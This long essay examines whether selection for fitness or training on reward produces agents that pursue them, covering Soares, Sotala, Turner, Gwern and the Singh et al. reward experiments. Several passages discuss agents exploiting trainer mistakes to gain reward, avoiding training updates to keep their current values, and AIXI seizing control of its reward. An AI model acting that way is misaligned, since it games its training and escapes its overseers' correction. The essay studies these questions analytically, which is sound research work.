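Contraception is better evidence, since people use it because they know that sex leads to children. Yudkowsky's explanation is that contraception arrived in a burst of new technology that was very fast compared with natural selection. Using it does not always reduce fitness, since a couple who have two children and can support both may end up with more grandchildren than a couple who have seven and cannot support them all. But it is hard to describe a healthy, prosperous couple as pursuing fitness with mistaken beliefs if they decide to have no children and do little for the children of relatives.

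### Soares's test

In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares (So8res, 2022) suggests a way for people to check whether they pursue fitness themselves. Suppose someone offers to replace your enjoyment of scenery and art with a module that better serves the same evolutionary functions, such as getting you to settle in safe places with plenty of food. If you object that potential mates like people who enjoy art, the offer also includes just enough extra attractiveness to make up the difference. Soares would still refuse, and he expects you would too.

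Soares gives a sharper version, in which someone offers to kill you now and use your atoms to build whatever would spread your genes most effectively. A creature whose goal was inclusive fitness would find this close to the best possible offer, but most people find it abhorrent. Fear of death doesn't fully explain the refusal. Soares says he would gladly let something replace him if it pursued what he would value on reflection, so he is objecting to the replacement's goal.

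Soares grants that people care about their children, often more than about anything else. He asks whether they would care less if the children gave up their genomes and moved to silicon. If not, love of children is a separate goal from spreading genes, though the two have so far coincided.

One objection is that telling others you would accept such an offer harms your reputation, and therefore your fitness, so a true fitness maximiser would also say no. This is a fair point about surveys, but people can also ask themselves the question privately. *Some humans are fitness maximizers*, a rebuttal on the forum LessWrong, instead disputes the word "maximiser". Its author, who later added "Deprecated" to the front of the title, had understood a maximiser as an agent making its best attempt, so a mediocre one might rely on proxies or fail to carry out the best plan. If relying on proxies is enough,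 every creature that selection has produced counts as a fitness maximiser, and the term no longer describes goals. As one reply in the discussion argues, there may be fitness reasons why evolution made you care about your children, but "that doesn't make them your reasons".

The test is limited because it relies on introspection about an offer that nobody will ever receive, and because it cannot be used on animals such as squirrels.

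### Sotala's reply: fitness measures selection

The argument so far assumes that evolution selected humans *for* fitness but produced creatures that pursue other things. Kaj Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, denies that fitness was the target. He argues that selection favours particular traits in particular settings, and that fitness measures how strongly it favours them.

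The arithmetic of selection makes his point easier to see. Let p be a variant's share of the population, w the average number of offspring its carriers leave, and w̄ the average for the whole population. If offspring inherit the variant from their parents, its share in the next generation is

p′ = p · w / w̄.

This is a simple form of the replicator equation. Suppose that 10% of squirrels carry a variant for burying nuts deeper, and that they leave 5% more offspring than the rest. If we set the fitness of the rest to 1, then w = 1.05 and w̄ = (0.1 × 1.05) + (0.9 × 1) = 1.005. Then p′ = 0.1 × 1.05 / 1.005, or about 10.4%. If the advantage stayed the same in every generation, the variant would reach half the population after about 45 generations. The equation has no term for what the variant does, so a variant for louder alarm calls would spread at the same rate if it had the same w.

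Sotala imagines a breeder who likes pale moths. Out of 100 moths, 36 have two copies of a gene variant for paleness, 48 have one and 16 have none. The breeder keeps all of the 36, three-quarters of the 48 and half of the 16. If each moth kept contributes 100 eggs or sperm, the pale variant leaves 45 copies for every one it started with and the dark variant leaves 32.5. The average across all copies is 40, so the pale variant's share rises from 60% to 0.6 × 45 / 40 = 67.5%. Sotala finds it odd to say that the breeder was selecting for fitness, because the breeder was selecting for paleness, and any other preference would also have given the preferred moths the highest fitness. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) compares four definitions of fitness and reaches a compatible conclusion. Under each definition, one can understand fitness as a measure of the intensity of selection, and one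 can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

In nature, the favoured trait keeps changing. Dark peppered moths did better than pale ones in sooty English cities, and pale ones did better again when the air cleared. Some bacteria produce a toxin and an antidote, which helps them while their neighbours have no defence. Once all the survivors are immune, the toxin is a waste of energy, and bacteria that don't make it become more common. Later the antidote is a waste too, and once no bacteria have it, the toxin is useful again.

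Selection can even lower average fitness. Sotala takes from a textbook the case of a fruiting bush that evolves a trunk and shades its neighbours. Using invented numbers, suppose bushes among bushes leave 10 seedlings each and a rare tree among them leaves 12, while trees among trees leave 7 and a rare bush in their shade leaves 4. The tree has the higher fitness whether it is rare or common, so trees take over and the average falls from 10 to 7. This is consistent with Fisher's fundamental theorem of 1930, which people often quote as saying that selection always raises average fitness. *Chapter 17 Notes*, published with an evolution textbook, warns against that reading because Fisher meant the theorem to cover only part of the change in average fitness.

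Sotala argues that in humans, selection favoured a mixture of desires, including desires for sex, having children, looking after them and making art, along with some way of weighing these against each other as circumstances change. He says that people still have all of these desires, and that limiting family size is not new. He cites fieldwork among the Ayoreo foragers of Bolivia in which 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. He also cites a 2022 survey in which only 22% of respondents neither had children nor wanted any. In his view, modern people with small families are still acting on the desires that selection gave them.

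### Whether the argument survives the correction

Several readers of *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* accepted most of its biology but rejected its conclusion. One pointed out that the causal order differs between the moth breeder and the sooty city. The breeder chooses a colour, and that choice determines which moths reproduce. In the city, the soot and the birds determine which moths survive to reproduce, and the favoured colour follows from that. The same equation describes both cases, but in the city, survival and reproduction are better candidates than any colour for the target of selection, because they stay fixed while the colour changes.

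A related reply is that selection can favour a single conditional rule, such as growing long fur in the cold and short fur in the warm, in both climates. A rule that covered every circumstance an animal might meet would amount to pursuing fitness, but so complicated a rule, and the brain needed to run it, would take too many resources. The favoured traits can therefore keep changing, as Sotala observes, while the selection criterion stays constant and no animal has it as its goal.

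Readers also disputed his evidence on family size. One argued that pregnancy is so demanding and so often fatal for the mother that infanticide is a very poor substitute for contraception. Another agreed that pregnancy is demanding but thought the risk of death was overstated, citing a German midwife who recorded one maternal death in 350 births. A third noted that forager societies maintained their populations, while many industrial societies now have too few births to do so.

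The hardest case for Sotala came from a commenter who asked why men do not queue at sperm banks. A few donors have fathered hundreds of children with little effort. Men can easily understand this, yet almost none of them donate. Sotala answered that sperm banks did not exist in the ancestral environment, so selection never favoured donating to them. That is correct, and Tooby and Cosmides give the same explanation. But it does not answer the commenter's point, because a man whose goal was fitness would donate even though his ancestors could not.

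The disagreement had narrowed by the end of the exchange. Sotala accepts a weak version of the argument, that a drive produced by selection will keep operating when circumstances change, even if it no longer serves fitness. He rejects a strong version, which adds that human behaviour now has nothing to do with what selection favoured. His critic replied that he had only ever needed the weak version, because an old drive can produce drastically new actions in a creature that can reason. For nearly all of human history people could do little about smallpox, and then they eradicated it out of the same curiosity, fear of death and concern for others that their ancestors had. Sotala agreed that the actions were new but thought those ancestors would have recognised the motive and cheered.

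They agree that human drives persist and that these are not drives towards fitness. Sotala's correction removes the suggestion that evolution had an intention which humans betrayed. It also affects how surprising the human case should seem, since people still fairly reliably do the particular things selection favoured, such as caring for children. *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting*, a 2024 discussion, adds that evolution produced bacteria and trees as well as humans, so what it appears to select for depends on which organisms one counts. One participant imagined that this would merely puzzle Yudkowsky or Soares, and it is hard to see how the existence of other organisms affects a claim about what humans want.

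### Miller's account of how genes steer brains

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller agrees that animals execute adaptations, but he is more impressed that most animals alive today pursue things that serve their genes rather well. This is difficult to achieve because genes are slow and perceive nothing, while the brains they help to build can see, learn and act within seconds. A brain that learns from internal reward also needs circuits that determine in advance what counts as success. Miller imagines an early swimming animal whose circuits reward it for approaching larger animals with sharp teeth, which it gets better at doing until one of them eats it.

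Miller thinks animals manage with many specialised motives and no master goal. A gazelle wants to eat green shoots and also wants to avoid a watching lion, and it acts on the stronger motive. Miller suspects that an explicit goal of maximising fitness would guide an animal's behaviour less well, partly because the cues to future reproductive success are too slow and unreliable to learn from.

In the discussion of Sotala's essay, one reader made a similar point, describing humanity as a runaway success by the standard of fitness. If a love of children and sweet food can lead to a population of billions, these proxies for fitness cannot be all that bad. Humanity's growth is good evidence about outcomes but weaker evidence about goals, because a population can grow enormously without any of its members wanting it to.

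Miller himself cautions that the record of 540 million years looks good partly because we see the survivors. Countless animals died because their circuits rewarded the wrong things, and he estimates that almost all vertebrate species go extinct within a million years. Nearly all surviving lineages may have motives that serve their genes, even if only a tiny share of all new reward circuits produce such motives.

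### What the human case can establish

A single clear exception is enough to refute the claim that selection on a criterion always produces a creature with that criterion as its goal. People who understand reproduction and could have more children, but prefer other things, are such an exception. Alex Turner, an AI researcher, uses them to argue against the assumption that training on reward must produce an agent that wants reward. The exception does not depend on the beetles or the turtles, and it still holds after Sotala's correction, because it requires only that fitness determined which variants persisted and that people do not pursue fitness.

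The claim that selection *never* produces a creature whose goal is fitness is far stronger, and natural history gives it little support. For almost all of evolutionary history, no animal could represent an idea like "copies of my genes", so selection had no fitness-seekers to favour or reject. A reader of Sotala's essay argued that a mutation which made its carriers care directly about inclusive fitness, without damaging their other abilities, would have spread through the population quickly. Such a mutation could hardly have arisen before there were minds able to grasp the idea. The absence of fitness-seeking squirrels may therefore reflect only which variants were available to selection. Tooby and Cosmides did make a stronger claim, that a goal such as "maximize your fitness" is probably impossible to build into any computational system, but their argument is about computation, and mismatched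 tastes and misdirected hatchlings are not evidence for it.

Human evolution is also still under way. If a heritable urge to have as many children as possible now existed in 10% of people and gave them 5% more offspring, the replicator equation implies that its share would rise to only about 11.4% in three generations, roughly the time since the contraceptive pill appeared. It would take more than a thousand years to reach half the population. The commenter who asked about sperm banks expected men to gradually evolve an inborn longing to donate if present conditions lasted for enough millennia. In the discussion of *Some humans are fitness maximizers*, participants disagreed about whether humans might eventually become fitness maximisers. Even a longing to donate would be a desire for a particular thing that spreads genes, and Soares's question about the silicon children would apply to the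 donors too.

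## The argument that reward shapes an agent without becoming its goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that a trained agent is usually not trying to maximise its reward. Many textbooks say that it is, and Turner believed this himself when he finished his doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning. He uses evolution as a counterexample to that view, but most of the essay is about how receiving reward changes an agent.

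Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. A squirrel would qualify if it reliably preferred a gadget that activated its satiation circuits without food to a real meal that didn't activate them. Wild squirrels don't face this choice. Eating normally brings satiation, so a squirrel that wanted food would behave much like one that wanted satiation. Because the definition is about choices, an agent can meet it without representing reward internally.

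In September 2023 Turner added a note that the essay addresses model-free policy gradient methods. Model-free algorithms do not plan ahead with a model of the environment. Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly, making actions that led to high reward more probable.

### From a bite of pizza to an equation

Turner's main example is going out for pizza with friends after work. The first bite releases reward in your brain, and credit assignment then picks out the thoughts and decisions that led to the bite and makes them more likely in similar situations. They might include the thought that it will be fun to see your friends, the knowledge that the pizza shop is nearby, the routine for getting out your wallet, and a rule for raising a slice to your mouth when you are hungry and the slice is yours. This strengthens habits and desires to do with friends, shops and pizza, none of which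 are about reward.

If you had been thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding", credit assignment would have strengthened that thought too, and you would have become a little more like a reward optimizer. But you would also have been thinking about the shop and the food, so the thought about reward would have received only part of the credit.

The learning rule REINFORCE, one of the simplest policy gradient methods, makes the mechanism exact. After each action it changes the policy by

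Δθ = αR∇log π(a|s).

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, which are its adjustable numbers, and Δθ is the change to them. The policy gives action a the probability π(a|s) in situation s. Moving the parameters in the direction of the gradient, ∇log π(a|s), makes the action just taken more likely. The learning rate α scales the steps, and R is the reward that followed the action or, in longer tasks, the total of the later rewards.

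Suppose an agent can go left or right. It has one parameter for each action, both starting at 0, and it goes left with probability

π(left) = e^θ₁ / (e^θ₁ + e^θ₂) = 0.50.

The agent goes left and receives R = 1. The gradient is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for θ₁ and −0.5 for θ₂. With α = 0.5, the parameters move by 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25 in opposite directions, to 0.25 and −0.25, and the probability of going left rises to about 0.62. A second rewarded trip to the left would raise it to about 0.71. If the first trip had brought no reward, the probability would have stayed at 0.50, and a reward of −1 would have lowered it to about 0.38.

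The policy computes its probabilities from the state s and the parameters θ. The learning algorithm uses the reward R only to change θ, so reward need not be an input to the policy. If someone removed the reward after training and froze the parameters, the agent would go left as often as before. This agent consists of two numbers and represents nothing, so reward cannot be its goal, even though reward is why it goes left.

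The pizza story doesn't match the equation perfectly, because the story is about thoughts and the equation is about actions. The essay originally claimed that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. Turner withdrew the claim in November 2022 as untrue in general, and now writes that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. The difference matters because the update changes every parameter that would have made the action more likely, including parameters that played no part in choosing it.

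Suppose your probability of taking a bite is 1/(1 + e^−z), where z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Let x₁ be 1 when pizza is in front of you, and x₂ be 1 when you predict that eating will be rewarding. You start with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, so the prediction has no influence on you, and you bite the pizza with probability 0.73. After one rewarded bite, with α = 0.5 again, both weights rise by about 0.13 because both features were present. You now eat partly because you predict reward.

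A feature for the blue tablecloth would have gained the same amount. Turner accepts that credit assignment could connect a prediction of reward to action in this way, but he sees no reason to single out that prediction. He asks why nobody worries that an agent that learns to put away trash in a blue room will come to seek blue walls.

One answer is that tablecloths vary between meals, and the blue one will often be there when nothing rewarding happens, whereas an accurate prediction of reward goes with reward everywhere. Turner partly concedes this. If training covers many kinds of task, from mazes to sonnets, all of them may strengthen thinking about reward, while each strengthens its own motives only in its own context. But he counters that the same training selects just as strongly for doing the rewarded activities. He has since revised his answer about blue walls in the case of language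 models, which may already have thoughts about reward when reinforcement learning begins.

### What agents value, and what reward is

Turner predicts that agents built from large neural networks will not come to value their reward signal intrinsically and above everything else. Turner also concludes that reward should not be understood as a statement of how good outcomes are. The two conclusions need separate support.

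He supports the prediction with a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever led the robot to deal with the trash. Turner replaces the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" to remove its pleasant associations, then asks why the robot, once it works out what the button does, would want to press it itself. Doing so would turn the robot into something that presses buttons and leaves the trash on the floor, so a robot that cares about trash has a good reason to avoid pressing it, much as Soares would refuse a replacement that did not share his values. Turner thinks this is also why people usually don't "wirehead", or stimulate their own reward systems directly.

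The argument assumes that the robot cares about trash before it learns about the button. If it bumped into the button early in training, credit assignment would make it more likely to press it again. Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee the effects of pressing it, just as parents keep cocaine away from a baby. This is sensible, but it means the prediction that reward won't become the robot's goal depends partly on how people arrange the training.

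Some theorems prove that certain algorithms end up with the policy that earns the highest total reward. They appear to contradict Turner, but he considers them irrelevant to real agents, because an agent that tried every action at least once would soon kill itself. One such algorithm, value iteration, keeps a table with an estimated value for every state and repeatedly passes the value of good states back to the states that lead to them. If cocaine on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, its value would spread back through the table until the policy was to go and get it. People do not work like this, and Turner thinks no real agent will.

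Designers often treat reward as a utility function, a score for how good each outcome is, but Turner thinks it is better understood as a schedule for changing the agent. Designers sometimes use it that way themselves. In reward shaping, they add small rewards for steps towards a goal, such as moving towards the trash, to speed up learning, although nobody values the steps for their own sake. de Font Reaulx, in 2026 lecture slides on what reward corresponds to in people, presents the same tension as a puzzle. Whatever plays the role of reward has to be simple enough to match innate signals that drive learning, but it should also be what the person basically values and tries to achieve, a requirement that Turner in effect gives up.

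Chris van Merwijk, who had co-written an earlier paper on the gap between a training objective and what a system learns to pursue, thought this conclusion was mostly about words. In the comments on Turner's essay, he argued that once people agree on how reward changes the parameters, they learn nothing more about the mechanism by refusing to call it an "objective". Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected that rewarding an agent for lying will tend to make it less honest, and that this is a good working rule even if we don't know exactly how rewards turn into motives. I think both are right about the limits of the claim, since a designer cannot infer an agent's goals from the reward function but still has to choose the rewards carefully.

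### Reward as the strength of an update

Sotala's essay on fitness said that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, and a reader proposed that reward likewise measures the strength of an update. In REINFORCE, doubling the reward R has the same effect on a step as doubling the learning rate. The agent's actions enter the equation through the gradient, and an agent can learn only from what it did. A squirrel that never looks behind the fence gets no update from the nuts there, however good they are. The reader concluded that the actions reinforced in training are a better guide to an agent's later behaviour than the reward function.

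As evidence, the reader cited experiments in which programs learned from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. The programs often performed well even when the experimenters replaced every reward with zero or reversed its sign. This is surprising, but the recordings already contained much of what the programs needed. Programs that learn from their own trial and error are sensitive to the choice of reward.

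The claim is accurate for a single step, except that the sign of R decides whether the action becomes more or less likely. Over many steps, however, the average REINFORCE update points in the direction that most steeply increases expected reward. If going left gives a reward of 1 and going right gives 0, the agent will eventually go left, and swapping the rewards will eventually send it right. Reward therefore decides the direction of learning among the things the agent tries, which is why textbooks can describe the algorithm as maximising reward. That description doesn't establish what the agent's own goal is.

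### Selection for reward and for whatever accompanies it

Turner uses evolution to answer the objection that training, because it keeps whatever earns high reward, will tend to keep agents that want reward. He argues that evolution selected for inclusive genetic fitness but did not produce creatures that optimise it. The general rule "we selected for X, so we get an agent that optimises X" is therefore false and can't prove anything about reward. He adds that the rule would still be false even if his essay were wrong and reinforcement learning did happen to produce reward optimisers.

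The example of humans and fitness refutes the rule that selection for X always produces an agent that wants X, but it doesn't establish how often this happens. Selection for X might produce such an agent in nine cases out of ten, with humans as the exception. Judging the frequency requires an account of how an agent selected for X can end up with other goals, and Turner offers one.

Suppose an agent gets reward if and only if it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object in its surroundings. Selecting for reward then selects just as strongly for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. Policies that sought reward, the goal or red objects would all go to the same place and collect the same reward, so training would reinforce them equally. Their behavior would differ only later, for example if someone painted the goal green and left a red bucket in the corner. Turner expects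 many things to accompany reward in this way, so selection doesn't favor seeking reward over seeking any of them.

The example depends on a perfect match between reward and goal. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who commented on the essay, thinks such matches are very rare. Trainers make mistakes, and a policy that chooses whatever it expects to bring reward will exploit them, while a policy that tries to do the task will not. He therefore expects training to favour the reward-seeker over time, although he grants that this is not a theorem. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, argued, for example, that an agent that learns from human ratings can almost always do slightly better by working out what the rater will like.

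In a population, even a small advantage like this adds up over the generations. But training usually adjusts a single network, where the order of events may matter. Steve Byrnes, who models much of the brain as a reinforcement learner, pointed out that reward and success at the task may go together in the first examples an agent meets. The agent could then come to want the task done, or reward, or both. If it wanted the task done, it might later avoid experiences that would change what it wants.

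Turner illustrated such avoidance with an agent that has learned to seek raspberries, which give a reward of 1, and now faces a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. If the agent foresees that eating the blueberry would make it seek blueberries, it may stay out of the maze, and the reward of 100 will never affect it. The commenter Jacob Cannell found this bizarre. He argued that an agent able to predict the update could also predict the larger reward, and that any sensible planner would go and get it. Turner answered that long before people knew anything about reward circuits, they had noticed that indulging a vice strengthens it.

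Cannell's objection assumes that the agent ranks its plans by predicted reward, which is the point in dispute. An agent that ranks them by raspberries could accurately predict the reward of 100 and still prefer raspberries. But Turner's agent has to understand its own training unusually well, and its trainers have to let it refuse the maze.

Christiano also argued that a great deal goes on in human brains besides learning from reward, so the fact that people don't pursue reward may reveal little about an agent shaped by reward alone. Fear of death and the wish for one's children to succeed did not seem to him to come from such learning. Byrnes replied that reward still has an outsized influence on what people come to want. Byrnes also wondered why fitness had come up in a discussion about learning within a lifetime. It came up because Turner's essay uses evolution and fitness to make its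 point about selection, and the brain and its reward in the pizza example.

### People who do value reward

Turner allows that an agent may value reward. Asked whether some people care about it for its own sake, he answers "I think so!" He expects generally intelligent agents to have some values concerning reward, but thinks these will be weaker than their other values and will develop later. He also calls the people who strongly value reward the best remaining evidence that an agent could do so.

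In a footnote, Turner considers a choice between pizza without any pleasure and the pleasure without the pizza. He thinks most people would take the pleasure, unless they were really hungry and needed the calories. If pleasure is the reward here, this is almost exactly the choice he uses to define a reward optimizer. But he says he doesn't know how pleasure relates to the brain's reward signals, so the two may differ. His definition also requires an agent to choose reward reliably, which one such choice doesn't show, and the same people might well refuse the pleasure of friendship without any friends. Still, pizza is an awkward main example for an essay arguing that people seldom seek reward itself.

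A comment on *Models don't get reward*, an essay on the same theme, gives a more modest version of the position. Trained agents may or may not be trying to maximise anything. If they are, they do so only because of training, and what they maximise may or may not be reward. Even an agent that seeks reward would probably not care about reward in future episodes (later runs of the task). This is easy to overlook because "the agent wants reward" does not specify how far ahead the agent looks, just as "the squirrel maximises reward" did not until we chose a discount factor.

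### Simple learners that build planners

In REINFORCE, the policy does not need reward as an input, but a designer can include it. Wei Dai, commenting on Turner's essay, suggested that a curious agent might then notice that a number in its input depends on its behaviour, and consider trying to increase it. Even if the agent decided against this, a slight change to its parameters would have made it decide in favour and brought more reward. Training would therefore push it towards maximising the number.

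Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner had prompted the essay, replied that if the agent never tries to increase the number, it never receives the extra reward, so nothing pushes it in that direction. A third commenter, Matthew "Vaniver" Gray, insisted that the push exists. The left-or-right example shows how both can have a point. Let "left" mean pursuing the number, with a reward of 1, and "right" mean ignoring it, with a reward of 0. If the agent pursues the number with probability p, the average change to θ₁ per decision is αp(1 − p). With α = 0.5, that is 0.125 when p = 0.5 but only about 0.0005 when p = 0.001. The push is about 250 times weaker, but as p falls, it disappears only when p reaches exactly 0.

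The essayist Gwern replies more directly, with an example from the neuroscientist Matt Botvinick. A program repeatedly chooses between two levers, only one of which gives a high reward. A simple network without memory, trained with REINFORCE, learns to pull the left lever. If training stops and the levers then swap rewards, the network will keep pulling left forever, so Turner's account fits this network exactly.

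Gwern then gives the program a network with a memory, feeds it the history of its rewards, and trains it with the same algorithm while the levers occasionally swap. After training, its parameters stay fixed. When the levers swap, it pulls the wrong one perhaps five times without reward, then abruptly switches. It behaves as if it held a model of the levers and updated the model after each pull. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the good lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, and that the initial chance of a swap is 1 in 1,000. Each failure is four times as likely if the levers have swapped, so it multiplies the odds of a swap by four. The odds rise from 1:999 to 256:999 after four failures and 1,024:999 after five, at which point the other lever is more likely to give a reward.

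REINFORCE has produced something that acts as though it had a model of levers and used it to get reward, even though REINFORCE itself contains no such model and makes no plans. A learning algorithm's simplicity therefore does not rule out that it will produce something that pursues reward. Gwern points out that evolution is the most familiar case. Natural selection cannot plan, yet it produced people who can, for instance when they think several moves ahead at Go because they want to win.

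This is a serious objection to any argument that goes straight from the REINFORCE equation to the agent's goals. It is less clear how much the lever experiment shows about goals. Gwern notes that the trained network could be replaced by a one-line rule that keeps pulling the same lever while recent rewards are high enough and otherwise switches. Such a rule would not normally be called a planner. In the discussion of *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, one participant similarly said that a policy that learns without further training is to be expected, and is almost no evidence that the network contains a search algorithm. The experiment also has no task apart from reward, so it can't be used for Turner's test of what an agent does when it can have the reward without the task, or the task without the reward.

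Evolution gives Gwern mixed support as well. It did produce planners, but they plan for food, company and winning at Go, and seldom for fitness. His essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes how a slow outer process, such as death or bankruptcy, trains and restrains a faster inner one that may be misguided. Gwern accepts that the existence of an inner planner doesn't settle what it plans for. He writes that a model-free algorithm may produce something that optimises reward, and a model-based algorithm may produce something that doesn't.

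Gwern also objects that Turner's essay covers only a narrow and largely outdated class of agents, and that readers come away with a far more general belief than it supports. He says the class includes neither current language models nor people, who plan at least for important decisions. Turner answers that he analysed only model-free agents but thinks the lesson extends further. He makes an exception for systems whose power comes mainly from explicit search for an explicit reward. The standard example is AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Turner agrees that AIXI would seize control of its reward, but he doubts that any real system comes close to AIXI.

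AlphaZero is harder to classify. It searches through possible moves, and Gwern says that its target is clearly the reward for winning. Turner denies that the system as a whole optimises reward, because its search relies on a neural network's estimates of how promising each position is. The network learned these estimates from past games, and they can be wrong about what leads to a win. The same question arises for any animal that considers its options before acting. A squirrel's brain might rank its options by the satiation it expects, or by nuts and safety, which it has learned to value because they led to satiation before.

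## How selection for fitness produces internal rewards that differ from fitness

A squirrel learns from internal rewards such as satiation rather than from fitness itself. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) found that, even in very simple simulated worlds, learning from fitness did not make learners fitter than learning from other internal rewards.

### Scoring a reward function by whole lifetimes

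In the model, an outer level stands for evolution and an inner level stands for learning within a single life. A fitness function, F, gives one score to a whole life, but the learner never receives that score. It learns from the rewards that a reward function, r, provides during that life.

To evaluate a reward function, Singh and colleagues gave it to a newborn learner, put the learner into a random environment, let it live for a fixed number of steps and scored its life with F. They repeated this in many environments and averaged the scores. The optimal reward function is the one with the highest average:

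r\* = arg max E[F(h)], over all r in R.

Here R is the set of reward functions the learner could have, and "arg max" means the member of R that makes the average largest. The history h is everything that happens when the learner lives in some environment and learns from r. The expectation E averages over environments drawn from a distribution P and over chance events within each life.

R includes rewards that track fitness. If F counts children, for example, such a reward is 1 when a child is born and 0 otherwise. The optimal reward is by definition the best in R, so it can't do worse than a fitness-based one. The experiments were needed to find out whether it does better and, if so, what it rewards.

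The optimal reward depends on the learner as well as its surroundings. A faster or longer-lived learner might do best with a different reward in the same wood. Singh and colleagues also expected the reward function to reflect what stays the same in every environment (nuts are food), and learning to supply what differs between them (where the hazels grow in this wood).

David Ackley and Michael Littman had combined evolution and learning in this way in 1991. In their simulation, as *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020) describes it, each creature inherited the starting state of two neural networks, one that chose actions and one that evaluated the results. The evaluating network stayed fixed for life and guided changes in the action network. Singh and colleagues later added a definition of what makes an inherited reward a good one.

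### The hungry-thirsty experiment

The first world is a 6 × 6 grid divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. One randomly chosen corner always has food and another always has water. The learner can move in four directions, eat, or drink, but it cannot eat while thirsty. Eating stops its hunger for one step. After drinking, it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each later step.

The learner lives for 75,000 steps and gains one point of fitness for each step on which it is not hungry. Water does not add to fitness directly.

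It learns by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table of estimates. For each situation and action, the table holds an estimate Q of the total discounted reward to come. After each action, the learner moves the relevant estimate a little way towards

r + γ × (the highest Q in the new situation),

with γ = 0.99. It normally takes the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally a random one.

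Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number between −1 and 1 to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. For each candidate they also tried several learning rates and rates of random action, and kept the best result. This was the winner:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| **Not hungry** | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The high numbers in the bottom row are rewards for eating, as expected. The top row penalises thirst. A hungry learner receives 0.04 less reward on every step that it is also thirsty, although thirst itself does not reduce fitness.

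The winning reward was compared with two rewards based on fitness. The simpler one was positive when the learner was not hungry and zero otherwise, and it did very poorly. The other could take any two values, one for not being hungry and one for everything else. It did better, but many of the 3,240 candidates did better still throughout the learner's life, and all of those penalised thirst.

The simple version probably failed because it gave the learner too little incentive to explore. All the estimates in the table start close to zero. If hunger has a slightly negative reward, any action that fails to find food soon looks worse than untried ones, so the learner tries those next. If hunger has a reward of zero, unsuccessful actions look no worse than untried ones.

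The penalty on thirst helps with credit assignment. Suppose the walk from water to food takes eight steps. A learner that gets reward only from eating has to drink, walk the eight steps and arrive before it is thirsty again, which happens with probability 0.9⁸, or about 43%. Then the value of the meal has to pass back through the table one step at a time until it reaches the act of drinking, which takes many trips. With the penalty, drinking improves the learner's reward on the very next step.

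A large penalty fails because it discourages trips to the food. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a typical trip brings four meals with a reward of 0.5 each, for a total of 2, and that the learner then walks the eight steps back to the water thirsty. At a penalty of 0.04 per step, the walk back subtracts 0.32, so the trip is still worthwhile. At 0.4 per step, it subtracts 3.2, so the learner gets more reward by staying next to the water. Learners like this in the experiment were thirsty far less often than the winner, but they ate too little. Fitness peaked sharply at a penalty of 0.04, and only a narrow range of penalties around it did better than no penalty.

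By the end of its life, a learner with the winning reward function regularly went back and forth between food and water. The reward function encoded that water matters, which is true in every version of this world, and the learner's table stored the route between food and water.

Singh and colleagues found their rewards by trying every candidate on a list of 3,240, which is not how evolution works. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, used an evolutionary search in which small programs that computed rewards mutated and competed. In the same hungry-thirsty world, the search found a reward that beat the best one on the list, partly because it could use values between those listed. Giving the programs random numbers as irrelevant extra inputs slowed the search relatively little.

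### The boxes experiment

In the second world, the food is inside two boxes, which are in randomly chosen corners of the same grid. When the learner opens a box, the box is half-open for one step and then fully open, when the food (Singh and colleagues call it prey) escapes. The learner has to eat during that one step, and its fitness is the number of times it eats. An open box has a 10% chance of closing at each step, and food reappears in it when it closes.

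Singh and colleagues searched 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on hunger and the state of each box. In one version, the boxes held food throughout the agent's life of 10,000 steps. In the other, the agent lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first 10,000, so it could gain no fitness during that time, whatever its reward function.

The best reward for this second version gave 0.5 for having just eaten with both boxes open and 0.3 with one open. A hungry learner received −0.01 if a box was half-open and −0.05 otherwise, so opening a box slightly raised a hungry learner's reward even when the box was empty. Learners with this reward spent the first half of their lives running between the boxes and opening them. When food appeared after step 10,000, they already knew how to get it, and they ate at an almost constant rate from then on. Learners with the best fitness-based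 reward, which treated all hungry states alike, started slowly because they still had to discover that opening boxes leads to food.

The two rewards also produced different habits later in life. The fitness-based learners mostly waited beside one box. Visiting both brings in more food, because an open box takes ten steps to close on average and the walk between the boxes is usually shorter. As with thirst, the effect could go too far, and some candidate rewards led the learner to keep both boxes open even more of the time than the winning reward did but left it too little time to eat.

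Singh and colleagues describe the box-opening as play and compare it to curiosity. The curiosity is narrow, since the learner is rewarded for opening boxes and not for finding out anything new, but it matches a pattern that psychologists had found hard to explain. Singh, Lewis and colleagues review the evidence in a longer paper on the same framework, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. In 1950 Harry Harlow reported that rhesus monkeys would work for hours on mechanical puzzles with no outside reward. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space before they eat, and will cross an electrified grid to reach it. Monkeys will press a bar to look out of a window.

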